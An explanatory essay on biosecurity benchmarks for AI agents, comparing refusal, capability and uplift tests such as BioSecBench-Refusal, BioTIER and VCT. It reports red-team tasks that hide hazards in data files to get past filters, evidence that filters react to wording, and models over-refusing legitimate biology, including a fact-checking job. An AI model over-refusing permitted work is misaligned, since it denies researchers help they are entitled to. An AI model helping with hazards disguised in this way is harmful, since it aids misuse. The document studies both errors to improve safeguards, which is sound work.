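# Biosecurity benchmarks for AI agents in the life sciences: how to design them, and the case for expert-written, annotated tasks

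## What biosecurity benchmarks for AI measure

A biosecurity benchmark is a fixed set of biological tasks, with a scoring rule, that tests how an AI system handles requests that could help someone cause harm. Biosecurity here means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology, for instance by a terrorist group or a state weapons programme. AI developers run these benchmarks on their own models, and outside researchers run them to compare different companies' products. The tests matter to working biologists too, because a system that refuses dangerous requests may also refuse their legitimate ones.

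The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes benchmarks from red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker and change their approach as the model responds, and from controlled studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, usually with automatic grading, so anyone with access to the tasks can repeat it.

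### The system under test

Many older biology tests asked a language model short questions and graded its answers. Much current interest is in agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as code, files and web search. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) anticipates agents that coordinate several specialised biological programs across a whole workflow, from planning an experiment to running automated laboratory equipment.

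A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. The same model can behave differently in different harnesses, so *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pairs of model and harness rather than models alone. A configuration is one such pair together with its safeguards, the measures a developer adds to prevent misuse.

Safeguards can stop a request at two points. The developer trains the model to decline some requests, and a refusal the model gives while working on a task is a model refusal. The provider also runs a separate filter on inputs and outputs, and a request blocked by that filter is an API refusal (the API is the connection through which software reaches the model). If an API refusal comes first, the tester can't learn what the model would have decided after looking at the data. Wintermute and colleagues found that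 the filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of their legitimate research tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls such filters safety classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces harmful output. When a classifier fires in Claude Fable 5, it passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of no answer.

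Biosecurity benchmarks exist because of dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose methods or results could also cause harm. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that scientists can do almost all biology with minimal risk to society. US policy uses a narrower term, dual-use research of concern, for work that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. The difficulty is that beneficial and harmful projects can require the same lab work. Anthropic gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

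### Four things a score can describe

Biosecurity benchmarks for AI measure at least four quantities, so a model has no single "biosecurity score." A high score is good news on some of them and ambiguous or worrying on others.

Knowledge is the simplest thing a benchmark can measure. A harmless question would be what a *k*-mer is (a run of *k* letters in a DNA sequence). WMDP, a multiple-choice test from 2024, tests hazardous knowledge in a similar way. A high score shows that the model can supply or recognise the right facts, but not that anyone could use them. Once most models score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI companies' evaluations and found that all the publicly described benchmarks had saturated rapidly, including those designed to measure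 practical laboratory skill. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of difficult ones still were, and recent models had made their gains on those.

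*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents can do. Agents had to write a script that makes a pipetting robot carry out a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA. They had a command line, Python, web search and the robot's simulation software, and a program checked whether the script ran and moved the right volumes of the right reagents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs. Nine human experts, with up to five hours each, averaged 0.20 out of 1. Some of their errors were in the programming rather than the biology, so the gap partly reflects coding skill. The researchers also tested scripts on a physical robot. An older OpenAI model wrote the scripts, a human assistant described the set-up and passed back error messages, and all three attempts produced the intended DNA.

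A laboratory that wants to automate its work would value a system with a high capability score of this kind, and an attacker would value it just as much. The score does not measure whether the system would help an attacker.

Refusal tests measure how readily a model complies with a request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) includes a harmless request for a plan to design a protein that binds EGFR, a human protein that some drugs target. Three AI judges record how far the model complied, but nobody checks whether the plan would work. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same set of prompts, which mixed benign, borderline and dual-use targets. Neither extreme is evidence of good judgement, since a model that refused everything, for example, would score 100% on any list of dangerous requests.

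Refusals also distort capability scores, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. Liu and colleagues therefore corrected their results for refusals and marked a score as low-confidence if the model had refused at least half the samples. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers run many of their capability tests before they add safeguards. Those tests measure what the model can do without safeguards, whereas refusal tests measure the safeguarded product that customers use.

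The last quantity is uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with AI help compared with other sources of help. A harmless test would give two groups of novices the same routine laboratory exercise, one group with a model and the other with only a search engine, and compare how many finish. High uplift means that people achieved more with the model, which is far closer to what security officials worry about than any quiz result. Such studies are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what they can ask people to attempt. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial from February 2026 that found no statistically significant overall uplift for novices using mid-2025 models, with hints of a gain on some steps.

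Marshall and colleagues' benchmark counts an answer to a dangerous question as a failure whether the answer is accurate or subtly wrong. They therefore caution that the refusal score sets an upper limit on the information a user could extract, but gives little indication of uplift, or how much further the user would get with that information.

### Why refusal has no answer key

Whether a system should help someone grow a virus depends on who is asking, what checks that person has passed and what the law allows. Wintermute and colleagues write that a refusal test has "no single correct answer". In their view, a developer might weigh the drawbacks and benefits in its own setting and reasonably choose anything from open access with minimal safeguards to refusing biology altogether. They would not hold a consumer chatbot to the same standard as a platform that serves verified scientists.

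Companies already sell access to models for biology according to who the user is. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of a model family for biologists, each with its own safeguards. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while the Research tier is for frontier biology and requires further approval. OpenAI also has a separate Trusted Access tier that lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for biology. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for the life sciences, to vetted organisations, and its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several models with more permissive biology safeguards. The same refusal could be right for an anonymous account and clearly wrong for a vaccine laboratory that has completed the approval process.

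Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluators should look at what a model enables people to do, even though government lists of regulated pathogens offer a clear line that is easy to follow. Modern biotechnology uses parts of organisms to confer new traits, and a list of whole organisms covers such uses poorly.

The reviewers of BioTIER had to reach consensus on every prompt. They sorted the prompts into three groups: content that a model should refuse to practically everyone, content for verified scientists, and content that it should never refuse. The boundaries between the groups are matters of judgement, but a benchmark can still have firm answers at both ends and leave the developer to set a policy for the middle.

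### Two ways to be wrong

Under-refusal is answering a request that should be refused. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company had disrupted since the previous December. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that it included five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which here meant enhancing dangerous viruses in order to study them. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that research efforts linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get past its access controls, though not as a sign of an imminent threat. It concluded that it needs information about such users' accounts and institutions to judge them, because the wording of a request often hides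 the intent.

It is harder to say how much harm a refusal prevents. Wintermute and colleagues point out that an attacker would need many exchanges with a model and feedback from a physical laboratory, and would also face other defences, such as DNA order screening. An attacker can also switch models. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model tested, answered 379 of the 398 BioTIER prompts that a model should refuse to the general public. One company's strict refusals therefore give limited protection while a comparably capable, more permissive model is easily available.

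The opposite error, over-refusal, is refusing a request that should be answered. It is sometimes deliberate. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, reasoning that misuse of such a capable model could be catastrophic and that a broad filter would at least let people outside biology start using it. Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers behind BioSecBench-Refusal, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 was "one of frustration".

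In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a September post on Constantinides's website, Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick describe a test in which Quick asked several models to research a way of preparing clinical samples. The method uses a soap-like plant compound to break open the human cells, so that the laboratory can remove human DNA and sequence the microbes that remain. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor Opus 5 answered, as did all four of the openly downloadable models they tried, and Quick graded those answers between 60% and 85%. The test used one prompt, and the same expert wrote it and graded the answers, so the test doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 refuses, but it does show that a newer model can refuse a question that an older one answered competently. Constantinides also found the filters erratic. In the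 same week, an earlier version of Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, had written a review of AI biosecurity evaluations. As he tells it in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), he gave a group of Claude agents the manuscript and his library of sources and asked them to check every claim and statistic. The work went well until the agents reached passages on subjects such as safeguards and evading screening. Nearly every model he tried then refused, so he gave up and checked the paper by rereading it. The biosecurity safeguards therefore removed a check on the accuracy of a paper about biosecurity.

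Over-refusal is a bigger problem for agents because a job with many steps can be stopped at any of them. Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal partway through a protein-design pipeline ends the run rather than producing a poorer result. They cite an earlier test of agents with protein-design tools in which three of six models refused every task. Even small refusal rates add up over a long job. If each step has an independent chance *p* of refusal, a job of *n* steps finishes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per step, a 50-step job finishes only about 36% of the time. Real refusals cluster around particular topics, so the formula will underestimate the completion rate for some jobs and overestimate it for others. A test made of single questions would miss this cumulative effect.

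Making the filter looser or stricter reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the filter has to get better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones. Anthropic attempted this in August 2026, when it rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's classifier to exempt benign uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%. The classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, according to the company, but it also continued to block professional biology.

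Revisions like that require knowing where the mistakes are, which an overall refusal rate doesn't show. Wintermute and colleagues found configurations that missed many concealed hazards and refused published, legitimate research at least as often. Making those filters stricter or looser would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. What must a set of tasks include for a developer to correct both?

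## Pairing concealed hazards with legitimate research

A benchmark needs both hazardous and legitimate requests, and the tester has to report the two results side by side, because a system can get a perfect score on one by refusing everything or on the other by refusing nothing. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes, calls a red-team result "uninterpretable" without a measure of how often the screen refuses legitimate work. Its tests therefore included 288 legitimate research requests. The screen refused none of them, though its true error rate on such requests could still be about 1%.

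Suppose a system refuses a share *h* of the hazardous tasks and a share *l* of the legitimate ones. Both shares are 100% if it refuses everything, zero if it refuses nothing, and about 40% if it refuses 40% of requests at random. In all three cases, *h* − *l* is roughly zero. The difference rises well above zero only if the system can tell the two kinds of task apart, which neither share measures by itself.

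Having both rates also helps to interpret a change in refusals. When Marshall and colleagues reran BioTIER on Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, the model refused 73.5% of high-risk prompts, up from 45.5% weeks earlier. Its answer rate on benign prompts had moved by no more than about two percentage points, which showed that the rise did not come from a cruder filter that blocked more of everything. The high-risk prompts alone could not have ruled that out.

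Earlier tests of general AI safety also paired harmful requests with safe ones. *OR-Bench* (2024) compared refusals of toxic prompts with refusals of safe ones. *AgentHarm* (2024), an early test of harmful behaviour by agents, included benign tasks alongside harmful ones. It also found that GPT-4o and Claude models refused more often in a chat-only version than when the task required tools, so a refusal rate from a chat test may not apply to agents.

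Legitimate tasks are hard to choose well. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of BioTIER's benign prompts, so these prompts mainly separated a few strict models from the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, answered 76.3%. The benign prompts tended to be shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, and the models answered them in a single turn without tools. A scientist is more likely to give an agent a folder of data, perhaps on a real pathogen, and ask for an analysis.

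### How BioSecBench-Refusal works

Wintermute and colleagues released BioSecBench-Refusal in July 2026. Fourteen subject experts wrote its 107 tasks, in fields that include microbiology, virology, immunology, plant biology and synthetic biology. The 61 Routine tasks are legitimate analyses that the experts adapted from published papers. The 46 Red-Team tasks are invented scenarios that resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Most tasks come with data files, such as genetic sequences or tables, that the agent has to open and analyse.

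The pairing is between two collections, one of 61 tasks and the other of 46. The individual tasks are not matched to differ only in their hazard, which limits what comparing the collections can prove.

The team has published one example of each kind. In the Red-Team example, the user wants to produce a protein but doesn't name it. Laboratories make requests like this every day, but an agent that identifies the protein will find that it is a toxin. In the Routine example, the user wants designs for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which can block the toxin's effect and could contribute to an antivenom. A filter for alarming words would probably stop the antivenom research and allow the toxin production.

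Some biologists might dispute the labels. A laboratory developing an antivenom may need a supply of the toxin for testing, so producing a toxin can be legitimate. The missing name is suspicious, but it can also have an innocent explanation, since companies keep unpublished proteins confidential. The Red-Team label therefore depends on an expert's reading of the whole scenario.

Each task reaches the agent in one of two framings. In the direct framing, the user asks for the work and the agent either does it or refuses. Graders have to separate runs that the provider's filter blocked from runs in which the model itself declined. In *BioSecBench-Function*, a later benchmark from the same company, Wang, Xu and colleagues did this by matching each run's output against the known wording of API refusals and having an AI judge read the transcripts for refusals by the model. A refusal rate doesn't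 measure the quality of the work, so an agent that attempts a Routine task and gets the biology wrong still counts as not having refused.

In the meta framing, the agent judges whether an AI system should accept or refuse the task on biosecurity grounds, instead of carrying it out. The correct decision is to accept Routine tasks and refuse Red-Team tasks. Comparing the two framings can help show whether an agent that carried out a dangerous task missed the danger or noticed it and continued anyway. If the agent also accepts the task in the meta framing, it probably never recognised the hazard. However, the meta framing may overstate how vigilant the agent would be in ordinary use, because the question prompts it to look for a biosecurity problem, which a real attacker would not do.

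Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times in each of 16 configurations, which makes 5,136 runs, and scored 4,627 of them.

### What the tests found

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Configurations with Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every configuration refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, so its *h* − *l*, in the notation above, was negative, and it discriminated worse on these tasks than a system that refused at random would have. The gap between the two refusal rates grew with biosafety level up to BSL-3.

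The experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to look harmless, so the result applies to a capable adversary who words a request carefully. In that setting, the safeguards mostly stopped legitimate researchers. A crude request for a weapon would presumably meet far more resistance, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards are worse than useless in general.

In most configurations, the filter blocked more tasks than the model declined. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model declined 4%, so about ten of every eleven refusals came from the filter. The model received only the 60% of tasks that got through, and it declined about one in fifteen of those.

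LatchBio, which developed the benchmark with the firm American Wetware, reports that the meta framing slightly improved how the models handled hazards. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of Red-Team tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 13% when asked to do them. LatchBio calls these estimates preliminary because the filters left so few decisions to the models.

The gain looks less impressive alongside the results on Routine tasks. Under a harness called PI, GPT-5.5 refused 60% of Routine tasks in the meta framing. The filter blocked 40% of all Routine tasks, as it had in the direct framing, but the model itself refused another 20%, compared with 4% in the direct framing. Asking the model to judge may therefore have added more false alarms on legitimate work than correct refusals of hazards. The comparison is rough because LatchBio doesn't tie the 4% to a particular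 harness, and if each task ran in only one framing, as the total of 5,136 runs suggests, some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves. A report that covered only the Red-Team tasks would have shown the gain but not the likely increase in false alarms.

A later model, Grok 4.6, did better on both halves. LatchBio found that it was the only model to score above 50% on both refusing Red-Team tasks and answering Routine ones, whichever harness it used. Its developer, xAI, reports in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) that it refused 59.2% of Red-Team tasks and completed 64.8% of Routine tasks. Nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. According to LatchBio, Grok examined the files, detected when their contents conflicted with the user's stated purpose, and distinguished between neutralising a toxin and redesigning one.

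The result shows that the tasks contain the information needed to recognise many of the concealed hazards. It also counts against the idea that a model can't refuse more hazards without refusing more research. But Grok missed about four in ten Red-Team tasks, and 46 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. If the three runs of each task count as one observation, the 95% confidence interval around 59.2% extends about 14 points either way, to below 50%. Grok's lead over other models may be solid, but it is less certain that Grok catches more than half of the hazards.

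### Do the filters react to words or to biology?

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on the wording of a request, not the underlying biology. They cite the higher refusal rate on Routine tasks and a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across configurations, which LatchBio attributes to a single trigger, the text of the request. If this is right, developers could reduce both kinds of error by building safeguards that inspect the data.

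The correlation is weak evidence that the filters are counting words. Configurations that refuse a lot of legitimate work also refuse a lot of concealed hazards, but differences in overall strictness would produce the same pattern. If several filters all assessed the biology imperfectly but had different thresholds for blocking, the ones with low thresholds would refuse more tasks of both kinds, so the two rates would rise together even if no filter counted words.

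Tests outside biology have found similar correlations. *OR-Bench* found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of safe and toxic prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a general test of safety, security and privacy, found a correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their rates of over-refusal. Within biology, Marshall and colleagues used a statistical method to find the main ways models differ, and overall tendency to refuse accounted for 61% of the variation. One would therefore expect a high correlation in BioSecBench-Refusal even without knowing what triggers the filters. The 16 configurations also amount to fewer than 16 independent cases, because some share a model and probably a filter.

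A high correlation isn't inevitable, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found almost no relationship between how often they carried out harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the models that complied with fewer harmful instructions refused more harmless ones. That fits with developers making a model stricter or looser overall, and BioSecBench-Refusal drew its configurations from only a few developers.

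The gap between Routine and Red-Team refusals is better evidence, because a difference in strictness cannot explain why a filter would stop legitimate work more often than hazards. But the two sets also differ in wording. Routine tasks generally used many terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning terms. A full test of the explanation would need four kinds of task: legitimate and hazardous, each with and without warning terms. BioSecBench-Refusal mostly has legitimate tasks with these terms and hazardous tasks without them.

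| | Warning words in the request | Few warning words in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate research | Routine tasks | Largely missing |
| Hazardous request | Largely missing | Red-Team tasks |

With all four cells, a tester could vary the words and the hazard separately. Weidener and colleagues use matched prompts in RefusalBench that hold the words constant and vary the hazard. Without the missing cells, the gap shows that the filters don't respond mainly to the concealed hazard, but not that they respond to individual words.

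At least two other explanations fit. A developer may have decided to block a whole topic, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Such a filter may correctly identify a request as vaccine research and still block it, because the rule covers vaccine research on dangerous pathogens. Or the filter may not have had access to the evidence. If the hazard is in a file and the filter checks the request before the agent opens the file, even an expert given the same input would miss it. A developer would retrain a filter that misreads words, narrow a rule that is too broad, and give a filter access to the files if it lacks it.

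LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests the last possibility on six safety classifiers that anyone can download. The researchers gave them 33 Red-Team and 40 Routine tasks, with the contents of the data files pasted into the text, and asked them to flag the dangerous ones. Llama Guard 4 did best, with 58% of its decisions correct, but accepting every task would have scored 55%. It caught 76% of the hazards and refused 55% of the legitimate research. Nemotron accepted 88% of the research but caught only 9% of the hazards.

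These classifiers still performed poorly when they could see the files, and disease names seemed to influence them heavily. Five of the six refused a genome-engineering toolkit for *Salmonella*, a malaria-control project and a study of how a meningitis virus binds. Llama Guard applied its label for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to actual hazards. It labelled most of the hazards it caught as misuse of a code interpreter, apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. Another classifier, Shieldstral, gives each request a danger score. It would score a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen legitimate task only 41% of the time.

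This is good evidence that names affect some filters' verdicts, but weaker evidence about commercial filters. Most of the six were built for general safety and had little or no training on biology. Long stretches of DNA letters made one of them, WildGuard, repeat itself or output invented sequences instead of a verdict. The experiment also didn't change the wording of the tasks, so the Routine set still had more of the alarming names.

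Gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning supports the explanation based on broad rules. The classifier identified the malaria project as defensive but still refused it. LatchBio's instructions counted defensive work as safe only if it gave no meaningful help towards a biological weapon, and the classifier classed a specific engineering design as failing that condition. It made a different mistake on a concealed hazard, labelling the design as ordinary crop research without checking the sequence data.

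Warning words can't fully explain refusals by commercial products either. In the test on bede.im, Opus 5.5 refused a request about preparing clinical samples that named no pathogen or disease. One case proves little, but this refusal looks more like a block on a topic than a reaction to an alarming word.

### Blocks, failed runs and denominators

If an API block comes before the agent has opened the files, evaluators can't see the model's own judgement. API blocks were common in BioSecBench-Function, in which Wang and colleagues gave agents 111 tasks that involve interpreting experimental data about viruses, bacteria and toxins. OpenAI's configurations refused 31.4% of attempts and Anthropic's refused 24.6%. API blocks accounted for 99.4% of OpenAI's refusals and all of Anthropic's. xAI's configurations refused in only 9 of 1,332 runs, and each time the model itself declined.

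But an API refusal can come after the agent has opened the files. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, describes classifiers that can stop a response partway through. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an automated check that may run before the user receives a response. By then the agent may have opened the data and revealed what it contains, so some blocks may be reactions to the biology. That would count against the theory that filters respond only to wording. LatchBio acknowledges that outsiders can't tell whether a block came from a check on the request, a check on the output or some other safeguard. Recording how far each run got before it was blocked would at least separate refusals that came before the agent opened a file from those that came afterwards.

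Failed runs introduce a smaller uncertainty. Wintermute and colleagues left 509 runs unscored, about one in ten, which probably raises the refusal rates slightly. A run that a filter blocks at the start ends before it can crash or time out, so most failures will be runs that got past the filter. Counting those runs as attempts to do the work would increase the denominator and lower the refusal rate.

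If a configuration refused in 40% of its completed runs and a tenth of its runs were missing, its refusal rate over all runs would be between 36% (if none of the missing runs would have ended in refusal) and 46% (if all of them would have). A shift of that size can't explain a range in refusal rates from 7% to 74%. It could matter for a narrow gap between Routine and Red-Team refusals within one configuration, especially if the failures are concentrated there. Each configuration had only 321 runs and 509 are missing in total, so the failures could be heavily concentrated. Counts of failed runs for each configuration and each half of the benchmark would show how much the missing runs could change each comparison.

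Counting refusals as failures changes the ranking in BioSecBench-Function, which measures whether agents get the biology right. Wang and colleagues left refusals out of their main score, and Opus 5 came first with 50.3%. When they counted refusals as failures, Opus 5 fell to 42.3%, Grok 4.6 took first place with 44.1%, and Opus 4.8 in the PI harness dropped from third to eleventh. With refusals excluded, Opus 4.8 scored 100% on one group of questions in PI and 58% in Claude Code, because in PI it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code. BioSecBench-Function also differs from BioSecBench-Refusal in counting timeouts and errors as wrong answers.

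### Who made the benchmark, and what they concede

LatchBio and American Wetware build tools for biologists, and their staff lose time when a model refuses ordinary research, so they have a reason to see over-refusal as a serious problem. LatchBio also has a reason to find safeguards inadequate, because its *Latch Biosecurity* offers AI developers benchmarks, audits and red-teaming. LatchBio says in a job advertisement, *Bioinformatics Engineer* (2026), that leading AI labs use its benchmarks to train models as well as to evaluate them. These interests are more likely to affect decisions made before the counting, such as which published studies to include as Routine tasks and how well to hide the hazards, than the counts themselves.

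Those decisions have a large effect on the results. Grok 4.6 almost never refused the legitimate work in BioSecBench-Function, yet it failed to complete about 35% of the Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. The same systems would have shown less over-refusal if the Routine tasks had looked less hazardous, and they would have caught more hazards if the disguises had been clumsier. The rates describe how a configuration handles these 107 tasks, and they can't be used to estimate how often it refuses biologists' everyday requests because the tasks weren't sampled from those requests.

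Wintermute and colleagues say they have too few BSL-4 tasks to draw a conclusion at that level, and they regard the results of the meta framing as preliminary. They also leave the choice of policy to developers, so a high refusal rate on Routine tasks may be deliberate.

The team restricts access to all but the two example tasks, as is usual for hazardous test material. Outside researchers therefore can't count the warning words in each half, reword the tasks or check whether a supposedly concealed hazard is visible in the data. They have to rely on the judgement of the 14 experts who wrote the tasks.

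## Why experts should write the tasks

Fourteen people decided what counts as dangerous in BioSecBench-Refusal. A developer who didn't want to depend on their judgement could fill in templates from a public database, or ask a language model for a thousand prompts. The argument for paying biologists instead has four premises:

1. Whether a request is dangerous often depends on biology that its wording does not show.
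2. Writing a realistic task of this kind takes working knowledge of the field.
3. The author of a task is best placed to record why it is or is not hazardous.
4. These gains outweigh the cost, small size and subjectivity of expert-written sets.

Published benchmarks offer good evidence that wording can hide the relevant biology, and very little on whether the gains are worth the cost.

### Hazards that the wording doesn't show

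Wintermute and colleagues hid the Red-Team hazards in data files. An agent has to transform the data, compare it with something else or infer something from it before the hazard becomes clear. In their toxin example, the text of the request would fit a harmless enzyme equally well.

The experts deliberately wrote deceptive requests, so their tasks don't measure how common such requests are in practice.

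Some dangerous requests are simple. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers with little training are more likely than skilled ones to attempt a biological attack, and that they stand to gain more from a model's help. They would ask basic questions, perhaps the same ones as an innocent beginner. Such a request comes with no sequence file to inspect, and the model doesn't know the user's purpose, which the user can lie about. SecureBio, a research organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, describes an exchange in which a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 offered to help if the user's goal was legitimate, then continued as though the user had shown that it was. A benchmark also needs simple requests like these, which people who aren't virologists can write.

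Models, as well as people, can sometimes spot a hidden hazard. Liu and colleagues report that some models in ABC-Bench recognised a hazard that the task had not named. Agents in BioSecBench-Refusal occasionally did the same. If models can find hidden hazards, perhaps they could also write tasks that contain them.

### Templates and generated prompts

For RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues inserted proteins from public databases into fixed templates and used the databases' own tags to assign each prompt a risk level. Anyone can apply the same rules and get the same prompts. The templates also make matched prompts possible, a control that BioSecBench-Refusal lacks.

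However, a tag describes a protein, not what the user wants to do with it. RefusalBench's rules put any protein with a "toxin" tag in the dual-use tier. A request for something that binds a snake toxin would presumably land there, and RefusalBench's measure of discrimination would reward a model for refusing it. BioSecBench-Refusal's experts classed almost the same request as legitimate research, because of its use in antivenoms. Weidener and colleagues also needed 15 control prompts that any well-calibrated model should refuse. The tags weren't enough for these, so people had to check by hand, for instance, that each prompt explicitly aimed to make something more harmful.

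Language models can write prompts cheaply and in large numbers. *OR-Bench* has 80,000 prompts produced with language models, whereas XSTest, an earlier test of over-refusal, has 250 handwritten ones. A larger set gives a more precise refusal rate and can cover many more phrasings of the same request.

It doesn't correct wrong labels, though. Suppose a share *e* of the prompts labelled hazardous are actually harmless. If *h* and *l* are again the refusal rates on hazardous and legitimate requests, the measured rate on the "hazardous" set will be (1 − *e*)*h* + *el*. If a system refuses 90% of real hazards and 10% of legitimate requests, and 5% of the labels are wrong, the tester will measure 86%. Adding prompts with the same error rate won't close this four-point gap. With 400 independent prompts, the 95% margin of sampling error is below five points, so beyond a few hundred prompts it may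 be better to spend money on checking labels than on adding prompts.

Another practical obstacle to generating hazardous tasks is that a model with its safeguards on may refuse to write them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a "railfree" version of an OpenAI model, without filters or trained refusals. Developers can use such versions internally, but most outside researchers would have to make do with the more permissive open models.

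Models may also overlook the same dangers. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt they should have refused on one BioTIER theme. A model that doesn't treat a topic as dangerous might also leave it out of a list of dangerous topics. This is a guess, since refusing a request and listing hazards are different tasks, but it is a good reason not to rely on models alone to choose what a benchmark covers.

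### What it takes to write a realistic task

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in April 2025, is the best-documented case of working scientists writing questions that outsiders could not. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, 221 of which include an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that much of the practical knowledge these questions test comes from lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than from textbooks.

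Each of the 68 contributors had at least a year of graduate-level research experience in virology, and the average was nearly six years. SecureBio recruited many of them around a virology conference, because it is hard to explain such a project in a cold email. The contributors submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and non-experts tried to answer it with a web search. SecureBio discarded the questions that the non-experts got right. The whole process eliminated more than a third of the submissions.

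The web-search check comes closest to directly testing whether writing such tasks takes working knowledge. An outsider who can't answer a question with a search engine probably couldn't have written it along with a correct answer.

This kind of knowledge is scarce even among virologists. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions SecureBio matched to their specialities. The format may explain part of that low score, since some of SecureBio's tests require people to select every correct answer and give no credit for partially correct answers. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. The first model to beat the median expert, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, more than a year before the test was available.

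Models have since moved further ahead. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, when SecureBio found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% that summer. Models that anyone can download score almost as high. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that the company's open-weight model scored 52.1% on the text-only questions, compared with 50.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Experts averaged 21.1% on those questions. Reflection AI says the full test has 279 questions rather than 322, so it may have used a different version, and its scores aren't strictly comparable with SecureBio's.

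These results make it harder to argue that only people can write realistic tasks. A model that troubleshoots experiments better than most virologists could probably also write a convincing question about an experiment. It may be worse at judging what matters. SecureBio's biologists found that the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work but still needed human input because of its limited judgement and perspective.

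Biologists have a gap in their knowledge too. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who designs these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. Designers have to reason from past cases, and a real attacker may find a route that no designer has considered.

Their Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which covers only bacterial threats, tries to make that reasoning systematic. The researchers outlined the activities an attack would involve, and ten biosecurity experts with technical and operational backgrounds revised the outline into 9 categories and 27 narrower elements. The same experts then listed 117 tasks that an attacker would need, or prefer, to complete. Next, 15 people wrote questions an attacker might ask during these tasks, with at least three people assigned to each task.

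This produced 2,991 questions. The researchers removed questions that were easy for a person to answer without AI, made no sense or were about terrorism in general, and merged duplicates. That left 1,361, from which the team later developed a benchmark of 1,010 prompts. Every prompt traces back to a task and a category, so a tester can see which parts of the process a model helps with most. On an unstructured list, a model could fail three-quarters of the questions and still answer all those needed for one dangerous task. The researchers share the ordered list of tasks only with vetted users, because it could serve as a plan.

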